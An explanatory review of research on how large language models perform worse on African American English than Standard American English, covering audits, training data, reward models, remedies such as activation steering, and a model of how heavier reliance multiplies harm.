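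*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models answered emails to a university library. The emails asked, for example, for articles on a topic or for a city's population in two different years. Each ended with a name chosen to suggest the sender's sex and race or ethnicity, and with the sender's role, such as student or professor. The researchers looked for words that appeared more often in replies to one group than to another.

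Wang and colleagues found no evidence that replies differed by race or ethnicity. Their method could detect differences, because it showed that the models adjusted their formality and vocabulary to the sender's role. By contrast, in a 2006 audit that the researchers describe, human librarians gave less complete and less courteous replies to queries signed with African American or Arab-sounding names.

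A model may ignore a name at the end of an email. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) made identity explicit in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, opening requests for career advice with statements such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". They combined 30 requests with eight identities that differed in age, gender and nationality. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B never refused to help, but GPT-4 used more cautious words such as "might" and "could" with younger men, and the emotional tone of Llama's replies differed between groups. The researchers didn't vary race, so their study shows only that a stated identity can affect tone.

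Neither audit checked whether the answers were correct, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the accuracy tests. Still, the results fit the view that a chatbot's mistakes depend more on how people write than on who they are. A Black professor who writes to a chatbot in SAE has little reason to expect the gap that Lin and colleagues measured.

The lack of a difference by race in library emails also doesn't rule out prejudice elsewhere. An audit that indicates race through a name or a statement could miss the hidden bias against African American English that Hofmann and colleagues found.

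### Current models

All of these accuracy tests are old by the standards of the field. Lin and colleagues finished theirs in December 2024, and the other researchers used models of about the same age or older. The models in De Timmerman and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, date from April 2025. None of these studies tested the leading systems of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

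The closest evidence about those systems concerns small, non-dialect changes to a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short problems that most people can solve in about a minute. Each group of four problems consisted of an original and three close variants, with changes such as different names or reordered clauses. The researchers ran each problem six times.

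The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model would solve all four problems in a group on four tries each. The same five models averaged 85.8%. A lower score is expected because all 16 answers must be correct. Even a model with a 99% chance of getting each one right would manage that only 85% of the time.

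Many of the failures involved images. On the groups that used only text, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group, it usually failed on just one of the four problems and solved the other three every time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from problems that a model got wrong on all six runs, so asking again would not have helped with those.

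Current models can therefore still fail on one version of a problem after solving others that are almost identical, so it is too early to assume that they handle every dialect equally well. But these results can't be used to estimate how much worse models perform on non-standard dialects, because the variants were all in standard English. Some variants also had different correct answers, so a model may have failed because of the new details rather than the wording. Kelly and colleagues also kept only problems that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes models look less consistent than they would be on everyday requests.

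The cheapest models were much less reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 69% of the problems on a single try, but its strict score was only 19%. If cheaper models are also more sensitive to dialect, the performance gap between standard and non-standard English will depend heavily on which model a person can afford or is given.

Researchers could test current models on ReDial's 1,216 pairs, but the result might be hard to interpret because the leading systems may now solve nearly all of its school-level math and short programming tasks in either variety. That would leave little room for a gap to appear. Harder questions would be more informative, as would requests closer to what people depend on chatbots for. The existing tests most resemble schoolwork, and none of them measured the quality of open-ended advice, such as a reply to someone who writes that their "chest be hurting".

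## Why models do worse on dialect, and what narrows the gap

LLMs probably do worse on AAE mainly because they learn from text that is nearly all in SAE. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in billions of documents, then adjust it to give the kinds of answers people prefer. AAE is scarce in the data for both stages, and some of the programs that filter the text and score the answers are biased against it.

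### What the training text contains

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 public collections of training text with software that estimates how likely a document is to be in African American English. The software flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in the general collections, and 0.0009% in one limited to educational material.

The true share is probably lower, because the software mislabeled many documents as AAE. Three AAE speakers checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They found features of AAE in 45% of the documents the software had rated 50–60% likely to be AAE, and in only 23% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the mislabeled documents were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

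The software flagged 3.1 million of Dolma's 2.5 billion documents as AAE. Even if most of those were wrongly flagged, the collection still contains far more AAE than anyone could read. This may be why models trained on such collections can usually answer a question in AAE if they can answer it in SAE.

Much of this AAE is unlike what people type to a chatbot. Deas and colleagues found hip-hop lyrics and company social media posts that resemble AAE. One of the lyrics they print, "Catch am, catch am! Thief, thief, thief!", appears to be Nigerian Pidgin. Lyrics may use *ain't* often, but they rarely include questions about a cough or a tax form. The three AAE speakers judged more than a quarter of C4's AAE texts unsuitable for an LLM to produce, though they often disagreed about which ones.

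Developers also filter out text they consider offensive or low-quality. Most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep SAE than AAE. C4's creators discarded pages that contained any word on a block list. The published counts imply that this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as AAE. Dropping a form of *to be* was the most common AAE feature before this filter, but it was much rarer in the text that remained.

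Deas and colleagues studied the training text, not the models trained on it, so their work is good evidence that AAE is scarce but not that scarcity causes wrong answers. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of AAE. If scarcity is the cause, it must affect more than grammar, since adding AAE grammar to SAE questions didn't reproduce the full drop that Lin and colleagues measured. A model also has to learn the speakers' vocabulary and phrasing, and lyrics are a poor source for how people phrase requests.

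### Programs that score the answers

In the second stage, many developers use a reward model, a program that scores possible replies to a message. They train it on people's choices between pairs of replies, then adjust the chatbot to give replies that score highly. If the reward model misjudges AAE, the chatbot can learn the same errors.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used software to convert both the prompts and the replies into AAE. Every model picked the better reply less often in AAE. The drop averaged four percentage points, with a maximum of seven, and was statistically significant for 12 models. For the prompt "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?", one model scored a sympathetic reply that suggested talking to a vet above a flat refusal when the replies were in SAE, but scored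 the refusal higher when they were in AAE.

That prompt is identical in both versions, so the wording of the replies must have caused the four-point drop. This limits what the drop shows about users, because chatbots normally write in SAE. In practice, a reward model mostly judges SAE replies to AAE messages, which the four-point figure doesn't cover.

All 17 reward models also gave replies higher scores in SAE than in AAE, even when the prompt was in AAE. A chatbot trained with them would learn to answer AAE in SAE. The conversion software may be partly responsible, because AAE speakers had rated text from one part of it as only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear preference. But most of those pairs were tweets with no prompt, which reward models aren't designed to score.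 The evidence that the models favor SAE is therefore strong only for AAE generated by software.

### An audit of six models

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) looks for the same preference in finished models. The researchers audited six open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They had Google's Gemini translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE and then back into AAE, which gave them three matching versions of each tweet.

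To measure preference for Standard American English (SAE) over African American English (AAE), researchers split the tweets and gave each model the first part. In one test, the model chose between an SAE ending and an AAE ending. After an AAE opening, four of the six models chose the SAE ending more often, from 55% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B to 70% for Phi-3. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was evenly split, and Gemma 3 chose SAE only 37% of the time. A second test measured how predictable each ending was to the model. SAE endings were more predictable for all six models, even after AAE openings.

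For every model, the preference for SAE was strongest in tweets with features such as negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Words before the verb, such as *done* in "she done finished", also had fairly strong effects, while habitual *be* had a smaller effect.

Both tests have weaknesses. An LLM wrote the SAE endings, and models tend to find machine-written text easier to predict than people's tweets, which in this collection include spellings such as "Fone" and "Upp". The predictability test therefore probably exaggerates the models' preference for SAE. The choice test depends heavily on where the researchers split the tweets. With a different splitting rule, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending 60% of the time instead of 40%. The researchers argue that this rule made the SAE endings fit badly for reasons unrelated to dialect. That is plausible, but the exact percentages show little when the splitting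 rule can change them this much.

The audit's evidence about understanding comes from a third test, in which the models labeled each tweet positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of the pairs got different labels in AAE and SAE. Bad translations could explain some of these differences, so the researchers looked only at tweets that AAE speakers had judged natural and that got the same label in the original AAE and in Gemini's translation back into AAE. Of these, 13% to 48% still got different labels in AAE and SAE.

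Llama 3.1 70B and the version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest figures, but both also changed many labels between the two AAE versions of a tweet, so they seem to have been unreliable at this task in any dialect. The other four models ranged from 13% to 21%. A changed label shows that the wording affected how the model interpreted the tweet, but it doesn't show which interpretation was right. The researchers didn't test how accurately the models answered questions in AAE.

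### Better instructions

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model what to do. Zhou and colleagues tried several instructions on academic questions in SAE and AAE.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 82.5% | 71.8% | 10.7 points |
| Answer as an expert teacher | 83.8% | 75.9% | 7.9 points |
| Take cultural context into account | 81.9% | 74.5% | 7.4 points |
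| Recognize the dialect | 81.7% | 74.8% | 6.9 points |
| Several of these combined | 83.6% | 78.8% | 4.8 points |

The combined instructions more than halved the gap, cutting it from 6.8 points to 2.9 for GPT-3.5. A developer could add them to every conversation at almost no cost, without users having to know about them. But even with these instructions, GPT-4 did worse in AAE than it did in SAE without them. The instruction to recognize the dialect narrowed the gap by 3.8 points, but 0.8 of that came from making SAE answers slightly worse.

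Another instruction, to give equally readable explanations, cut the difference in reading ease between GPT-4's replies to SAE and AAE from 8.0 points to 2.7, but the accuracy gap fell only from 10.7 points to 9.9. A developer who checked only the style of the replies would think the problem was nearly solved, although AAE speakers would still get almost as many extra wrong answers as before.

### Translating the question first

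A program could also translate each message into SAE before the model answers it. A perfect translation would close the accuracy gap, because the model would receive the same question whichever variety the user wrote in. Recent models seem able to do this. In the audit, Gemini failed to produce a clean translation for only 16 of 17,495 tweets, and three AAE speakers who checked 2,000 of the results mostly agreed that they kept the original meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that translation needs an extra model and erases the dialect, but gives no figure for how much it helps.

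Rewriting questions has also helped with a problem unrelated to dialect, which is that models answer some questions differently when users mention their age, race or job. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, used a program that removes such statements before the model answers, if they have no bearing on the question. Across 18 identities, this cut the variation in answer quality by 77% on average. Telling the model to ignore the user's identity worked less reliably, and in tests with harmful requests it increased the variation by 32%. The differences were small to begin with, though. In most tests, the scores for different identities were less than one point from their average.

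Dialect is harder to remove than a personal detail. A program can delete "I am a senior citizen" and leave the question intact, but AAE is in the wording of the question itself, so the program has to translate it, which requires interpreting AAE correctly. If it turned "my chest be hurting", which means the pain recurs, into "my chest is hurting", neither the chatbot nor the user would have any sign of the mistake. Showing users the translation would let them correct it, but would also give them more work.

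### Training on dialect, and adjusting activations

Training a model on more AAE addresses the likely cause most directly, but a model trained on AAE generated by software may still struggle with the wording that real speakers use. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that some earlier attempts to add dialect to training data made models less accurate in SAE. Mire and colleagues also warn that models that understand AAE better could make it easier to surveil its speakers.

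The audit's researchers developed a method called activation steering, which changes how a model behaves without retraining it. An LLM turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through dozens of layers that each change them a little. If an AAE sentence and its SAE translation produce different activations, adding the typical difference should push the model from one variety towards the other. The method has four steps:

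1. Run 7,000 matching pairs through the model and record the activations at the end of each opening.
2. Subtract the SAE activations from the AAE activations and average the results. For each layer, this gives a "dialect direction" that points from SAE towards AAE.
3. Find the layers that matter most. The researchers scrambled the numbers that represent the AAE words, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where this moved the model furthest towards AAE endings.
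4. Add some of the dialect direction to the activations in those four layers whenever the model runs.

The last step adds *βwv* to a layer's activations, where *v* is the dialect direction for that layer, *w* is larger for layers that matter more, and *β* sets the overall strength. If *β* is too high, the model starts to use AAE where it doesn't belong. At the highest setting, Phi-4 chose an SAE ending for 68% of SAE openings, down from 89%.

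The researchers compared steering against two kinds of instruction and a light form of extra training that trains a small add-on without changing the original model. The table shows average improvements across the six models, calculated from their results.

| Remedy | More tweets with the same label in AAE and SAE | More AAE endings after AAE openings |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that the dialects are equivalent | 2 points | 4 points |
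| Showing it four worked examples | 4 points | 7 points |
| Light extra training on matching text | 3 points | 9 points |
| Activation steering | 8 points | 21 points |

The first column comes closer to measuring understanding, while the second measures which variety the model favors when it continues a text. Steering had the largest effect on both, but it changed the model's writing much more than its reading. Even the first column is an imperfect measure of understanding, because two labels can match and both be wrong.

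Steering had little effect on general ability. Scores on two standard tests, one of academic knowledge and one of school math, changed by at most 2.5 points, which is within the range of chance. But those questions were in SAE, so the scores don't show whether a steered model would answer more AAE questions correctly, which would be the most useful thing to test next.

Steering clearly improved the writing. Three AAE speakers compared steered and unsteered endings for 200 AAE openings, without knowing which was which. In 73% of judgments they said the steered ending matched the dialect better, and in 10% they chose the unsteered one. They also found steered endings exaggerated less often (5% versus 35%). The speakers belonged to the research team, but the lead is so large that this probably matters little. The method requires access to the model's activations, so a company could use it in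 its own chatbot but a user can't.

### Longer reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning narrowed GPT-4o's gap in the tests by Lin and colleagues, possibly because the model translates the question into SAE as it works. This method needs no dialect data, but every answer takes more time and computing power, so people on free or cheap versions may get less step-by-step reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues also told their models to reason step by step, but all seven still did worse in AAE. Reasoning probably helps most when a model has to keep track of many conditions, and less when the difficulty is a single word, because a model that misreads *be* at the start can reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

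### Choosing how a chatbot replies

Some of these remedies make chatbots write more AAE, which many AAE speakers don't want. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety an LLM should use in seven situations. The options were always SAE, always AAE, automatic matching, a setting they could switch themselves, or no preference. Participants most often chose SAE or the switch. They leaned towards SAE for formal tasks such as email and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Automatic matching was more acceptable when the LLM was completing their text messages.

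In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), 12 university students who regularly used AAE read conversations with chatbots in roles such as doctor and teacher. They rated the SAE chatbot above all nine AAE versions on qualities such as warmth, with especially wide gaps on trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Stronger AAE tended to get worse ratings. In the larger experiment by Basoah and colleagues, most participants also picked the model that wrote SAE. But Finch and colleagues converted only the chatbot's side of the conversation into AAE, so the students were judging, for example, a doctor who used AAE with a patient who didn't. They might have rated the AAE versions higher if both speakers had used AAE.

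Eight students who heard the conversations gave the highest ratings to a chatbot that had an African American voice but used Standard American English wording. They rated it above a chatbot with the same wording and a standard American voice. People may therefore want a chatbot to sound familiar without wanting it to imitate their grammar.

People's reluctance may also depend on how well models write AAE, and the evidence on that conflicts. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans judge passages without knowing whether a person or an LLM had written them. Participants rated how much each passage sounded like something a Black American would say, on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews averaged 1.01, while the speakers' own words averaged 0.39. The higher score doesn't mean the model was more authentic than the speakers, since it may have used more of the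 features that people associate with AAE. On average, participants didn't find the models' continuations of interviews mocking, but Llama 3's continuations of tweets were borderline.

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted grammatical features in recorded interviews with AAE speakers and in interviews generated by three LLMs. The speakers used negative concord in about 515 of every 10,000 sentences, while the models used it in between 23 and 231. Gemma 2 used *ain't* three times as often as the speakers did, and GPT-4o mini hardly used it at all. The generated life stories also repeated stereotypes of poverty, crime and absent fathers, with basketball or the army as the way out.

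GPT-4o mini did well in one study and badly in the other, probably in large part because the instructions differed. Sandoval and colleagues gave the models real AAE to continue, along with two to five more examples. Dunlap and McCoy gave them only a role, such as an African American woman from a particular city, and asked for a long life story. With no real AAE to imitate, the models produced stereotypes. A chatbot that switched to AAE because it guessed the user's race would be in a situation closer to Dunlap and McCoy's study.

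People who prefer replies in SAE may still object when a chatbot changes their own words, such as in a text to a sister. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research by Basoah and colleagues in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

Understanding AAE and writing it are therefore separate goals. Nearly every AAE speaker needs a chatbot that understands AAE, but fewer need one that writes it. A chatbot could read AAE accurately, reply in SAE by default and offer a setting for people who want something else. Reward models that favor SAE replies would suit that default, but they could make the chatbot worse at writing AAE for the people who ask for it.

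## How heavier reliance multiplies the harm of a performance gap

A wrong answer from a chatbot harms someone only if she asks a question, gets a wrong answer, acts on it and loses something by doing so. Her expected harm is therefore a product:

expected harm = *N* × *e* × *a* × *c*

- *N* is the number of questions she asks in a given period, such as a year.
- *e* is the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong. The dialect gap raises it.
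- *a* is the chance that she acts on a wrong answer instead of noticing the mistake or ignoring it.
- *c* is the average cost of acting on a wrong answer, such as a lower grade or a late trip to the emergency room.

The factors multiply because each applies only to the cases left by the one before, so halving any of them halves the harm. If a user asks 200 questions and 10% of the answers are wrong, she gets 20 wrong answers. If she acts on half of those, 10 do harm.

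Reliance can affect how many questions people ask, how likely they are to act on a wrong answer and how much harm each one does, but not the chatbot's error rate. Dana, the uninsured mother who asks a chatbot about her son's asthma, might ask twice as many questions as Ruth, be twice as likely to act on a wrong answer and suffer twice the harm each time. She would then bear eight times Ruth's harm even if the chatbot were equally accurate for both. If she also wrote in AAE, and that raised the chatbot's error rate by 69%, she would bear 13.5 times as much. Closing the dialect gap would cut Dana's harm by about 40%, to eight times Ruth's.

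### A worked example

In the tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o got 16.8% of questions wrong in SAE and 28.4% in AAE. The table shows how many wrong answers those rates would give a light user and a heavy user.

| | All questions in SAE | All questions in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 16.8 wrong | 28.4 wrong |
| 200 questions | 33.6 wrong | 56.8 wrong |

The heavy user who writes AAE gets 40 more wrong answers than the light user who writes SAE. Of those, 16.8 come from asking more questions and 11.6 from the dialect gap. Adding these two separate effects would miss the remaining 11.6, which arise only when the two combine, because the higher error rate also applies to her second hundred questions.

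Heavier use can multiply the harm without making the chatbot any worse. Closing the gap would spare this heavy user 23.2 wrong answers and a light user of AAE only 11.6, so fixing it matters more for heavy users.

### Trying other numbers

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Going from SAE to AAE multiplied GPT-4o's error rate by 1.69 but o1's by 1.24. Black adults are 1.07 times as likely as White adults to use chatbots at all, according to Pew Research Center, and 1.75 times as likely to use them for mental health advice, according to KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026). Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey, found that 35% of Black adults and 29% of White adults used chatbots for health, a ratio of 1.21.

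| Ratio of use, Black to White adults | Harm ratio with o1's gap (1.24) | Harm ratio with GPT-4o's gap (1.69) |
|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot use (1.07) | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Health (1.21) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Mental health advice (1.75) | 2.2 | 3.0 |

These products, which range from about 1.3 to 3.0, illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of real harm. The surveys counted people who use chatbots, not the questions they ask. If Black users also use chatbots more often, the ratio of questions is higher than the ratio of users. The error rates come from programming, math, logic and planning problems, and nobody knows whether the gap is similar for questions about panic attacks.

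The table is also calculated as if Black adults write to chatbots only in AAE. If they wrote one message in ten in AAE and the rest in SAE, GPT-4o's error rate for them would be just under 18%, compared with 16.8% for SAE alone, and the ratio between the two would be 1.07 instead of 1.69. The products in the right-hand column would range from about 1.1 to 1.9, and nearly all of the difference in the mental health row would come from use.

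### More questions also bring more right answers

The main objection to this argument is that it counts only mistakes. In the worked example, the heavy chatbot user who speaks AAE gets 143 right answers, and the light user who speaks SAE gets 83. Someone who would otherwise have had no answers at all may be much better off with 143 right ones and 57 wrong ones.

To see when she is better off, let *b* be the average benefit of acting on a right answer, and suppose she acts on every answer. Each question is then worth (1 − *e*)*b* − *ec* to her on average. If her only alternative is no answer, which is worth nothing, asking pays as long as (1 − *e*)*b* is greater than *ec*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

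*c*/*b* < (1 − *e*)/*e*

With GPT-4o's error rates, the right-hand side is about 5.0 for SAE and 2.5 for AAE. An SAE speaker therefore benefits from asking as long as a wrong answer does less than about five times as much harm as a right answer does good. For an AAE speaker, the limit is about two and a half times. The next table gives the net benefit, counting the benefit of one right answer as 1.

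| Cost of a wrong answer | 100 questions in SAE | 100 questions in AAE | 200 questions in AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +66 | +43 | +86 |
| 2 | +50 | +15 | +30 |
| 4 | +16 | −42 | −84 |

Doubling the number of questions doubles the net gain or loss. When mistakes do little harm, as with ideas for dinner, a heavy user who writes AAE benefits more overall than a light user who writes SAE, though she gains less per question. When a mistake does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the same chatbot helps people who write SAE and harms people who write AAE, and the harm grows with every question. A wrong answer about whether a child's breathing trouble can wait until morning could easily do more harm than that.

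The condition changes if she could get an answer to each question from another source, such as a search engine, with an error rate of *e*₀. The stakes are the same either way, so *b* and *c* drop out and the chatbot is better whenever *e* is less than *e*₀. If the search engine led her to a wrong answer 20% of the time, GPT-4o would be better for questions in SAE and worse for questions in AAE.

### Chatbots against people's usual sources

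Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written scenarios describing a patient's symptoms, history and habits. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

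When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right course of action about as often as people using their normal sources, but named a relevant condition less often.

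The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the user's first message lacked necessary details. Participants then often failed to pick the right suggestion from the two or so that a model typically offered. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

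This changes how the harm formula applies to medical questions. Lin and colleagues' test questions contained every detail a model needed, but a worried person has to decide what to mention. The error rate that matters is for the person and the chatbot together, and it may be far above 16.8% in any dialect. If 65 of every 100 SAE speakers ended up with the wrong condition, 12 more errors per 100 AAE speakers would make their error rate only 18% higher, not 69%.

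But the trial also makes the dialect gap more worrying for people who have other sources. Participants with an LLM were no better at choosing what to do than those without one. If that holds for SAE speakers, any additional errors in AAE would leave AAE speakers worse off than if they had used a search engine. Bean and colleagues didn't test this.

Their results may not carry over to today's chatbots or to the United States. The trial ran from August to October 2024, its participants had no real symptoms, and the National Health Service's website may be better than the sources many Americans would think to use. Knowledgeable users can also do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with an LLM correctly diagnosed 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without.

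Newer tests suggest that chatbots are still weak at advising people when to seek care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, told more than half of the patients with emergencies to be seen within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. The test format may account for part of that share. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compares exam-style questions with messages written the way patients write, and argues that the exam format causes some of the failures.

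A good doctor who isn't sure what a patient means will ask. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models do the same. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with instructions meant to help. This matters for dialect speakers because a question such as "Does it hurt right now, or does it keep coming back?" would clear up most misreadings of "my chest be hurting".

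### Whether people notice the mistakes

The chance of acting on a wrong answer, *a*, seems to be high. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, which the researchers secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

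People therefore caught only a few of the mistakes. Putting these figures into the break-even condition raises the limit from 5.0 to about 5.8 for SAE and from 2.5 to about 2.9 for AAE, so this much skepticism protects people only slightly.

The experiment also shows how a flawed chatbot can still be useful. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that participants solved about 46% of the problems unaided, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with GPT-4o, its error rates would give average scores of about 64% in SAE and 60% in AAE, both well above 46%. Access to the chatbot would lower the average score only if it were wrong more than 62% of the time. However, most people got these puzzles wrong on their own, and the harm from a wrong answer was no greater than the benefit from a right one.

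Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) found that paying participants for accuracy and giving them immediate feedback made them much more likely to reject bad advice, but they still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Outside a laboratory, feedback is slow or never comes. Someone who takes poor advice about a rash may see the rash clear up anyway and trust the chatbot more.

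Heavy users may also be more likely to accept a chatbot's answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who used chatbots more often trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33). If so, multiplying a group's average number of questions by its average acceptance rate underestimates the harm. Suppose half of a group asks 50 questions each and acts on 40% of wrong answers, while the other half asks 150 each and acts on 80%. The averages are 100 questions and 60%, but the group acts on 17% more wrong answers than those averages imply, because the people who ask more questions also act on a larger share of the wrong answers they get.

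Experience also has a benefit. Regular users knew more about how chatbots work (a correlation of 0.41), and people who knew more gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. But Yazan and colleagues found that a friendly tone made people more likely to agree with a wrong answer, which is a particular concern for emotional support, where users want that tone.

It is unclear whether acceptance of chatbots' answers differs by race. KFF's *Health Misinformation Tracking Poll*, an older survey, found Black and Hispanic adults somewhat more likely than White adults to have confidence in health information from chatbots. The poll didn't measure whether respondents acted on that information.

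### Free and cheaper models

A person's choice of model can affect the quality of the answers they get more than their dialect does. In tests by Lin and colleagues, o1 made fewer errors in AAE (13.4%) than GPT-4o made in SAE (16.8%).

Weaker models can look fairer if we compare only the ratio of error rates. The smallest Llama model got 51.1% of questions wrong in SAE and 52.0% in AAE, a ratio of 1.02. But at that rate, a user who asked 200 questions in AAE would get 104 wrong answers, nearly twice as many as from GPT-4o. A developer could reach a ratio of 1 by making a chatbot equally bad for everyone, so any measure of fairness must also include the number of errors.

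People who use chatbots because they are short of money are probably more likely to use free versions. Pew's June survey found that 22% of adults used chatbots for health partly because they cost little or nothing. If free versions run on weaker models, these users face a higher error rate even before any effect of dialect, and a mistake may harm them more because they can't easily pay to fix it.

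### Seeing a professional afterwards

A doctor or therapist can catch a chatbot's mistake before it does much damage, but people follow up with one less often about mental health than about physical health. If professionals caught every mistake, and people were equally likely to follow up on right and wrong answers, KFF's follow-up rates would leave 42% of mistakes about physical health and 58% of those about mental health uncorrected. Mental health is also where the racial difference in use is largest.

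People are more likely to follow up on some chatbot answers than others. Many ask because they want to know whether they need a doctor. KFF found that 16% of adults had used AI to help decide this about their physical health, and Pew later found 15% using chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor. If a chatbot wrongly says the symptoms can wait, the person is less likely to see someone who could correct the mistake. A needless alarm is much more likely to be corrected, because the person then goes to a doctor, who can say that nothing is wrong.

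### Harm from right answers

For schoolwork, the formula leaves out a harm that does not depend on errors. A student who copies a correct answer gets a good mark but may learn nothing from the assignment.

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 52 causal studies of AI in education. They concluded that AI was more likely to help students learn when students used it to understand new material than when they had it produce work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), for example, college students who used AI mainly to draft essays wrote better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. Chen and colleagues (2026) found that beginners who had ChatGPT write whole programs did well on a coding task but showed little understanding of the code.

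This kind of harm grows with use whether or not the chatbot understands AAE. It may even shrink as the error rate rises, if mistakes force students to think. Even a fair chatbot could therefore leave Black teenagers worse off if the 18% who do all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots mainly have them write the answers. If they mainly ask for explanations, heavier use could narrow gaps in achievement. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these uses.

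Some disadvantaged students do seem to benefit. Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 770 Taiwanese high school students the same AI tutor for a programming course and varied how it ordered the practice problems. Adapting the order to each student raised scores on an exam taken without AI by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations. Beginners and students at lower-ranked schools gained most. But Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI widens or narrows educational inequality. Students' opinions are not a reliable guide, because several studies found that students enjoyed working with AI more but did not learn more.

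### Users who can leave and users who can't

So far the number of questions and the error rate have been independent, but people who keep getting bad answers may stop asking. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when they do and the developer keeps retraining the product on data from whoever remains. In their model, the expected number of users from group *k* in the next round is:

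users next round = users now × *ν*(*R*) + *b*

Here *R* is the group's average error, *ν*(*R*) is the share of users who stay, and *b* is now the number of newcomers. The share who stay falls as errors rise.

After each round, the developer trains a new version to minimize the average error across all users. A small group counts for little in that average. If some of its members leave, it counts for even less, so the next version works worse for those who remain, and more of them leave. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began equal in size and equally well served. Chance differences were enough to start this cycle, and after 500 rounds one group had almost vanished from the data.

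The researchers proposed a training method that gives extra weight to the examples with the highest errors, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. To test it, they had online workers retype tweets in AAE or SAE using an autocomplete program, then say whether they would keep using the program. In simulations based on their answers, the method increased retention among AAE users from 70% to 85% and only slightly lowered it among SAE users. The workers were copying other people's tweets, so this is weak evidence about how AAE speakers would react to a product that handled their own writing badly.

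Quitting a chatbot also protects people from further mistakes. In one version of the model, everyone quits after their first wrong answer, so each person gets exactly one, whatever their dialect. With GPT-4o's error rates, an SAE speaker would get about five right answers first and an AAE speaker about two and a half. The dialect gap would leave AAE speakers with fewer useful answers, but not more wrong ones.

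Someone like Dana, who has nobody else to ask, can't protect herself this way. She keeps asking, and the mistakes add up at the full rate. The multiplication argument is therefore strongest for people with no alternative, though they also benefit most from the right answers.

If people like her stay, their group doesn't shrink, so the spiral Hashimoto and colleagues describe doesn't have to begin. Heavy users might even get better service over time, because they supply more of the conversations a developer could train on. This effect is probably small for LLMs, which learn mostly from text their users didn't write. It also depends on AAE speakers continuing to write in AAE. If they switch to SAE to get better answers, AAE disappears from the conversations just as it would if they had left.

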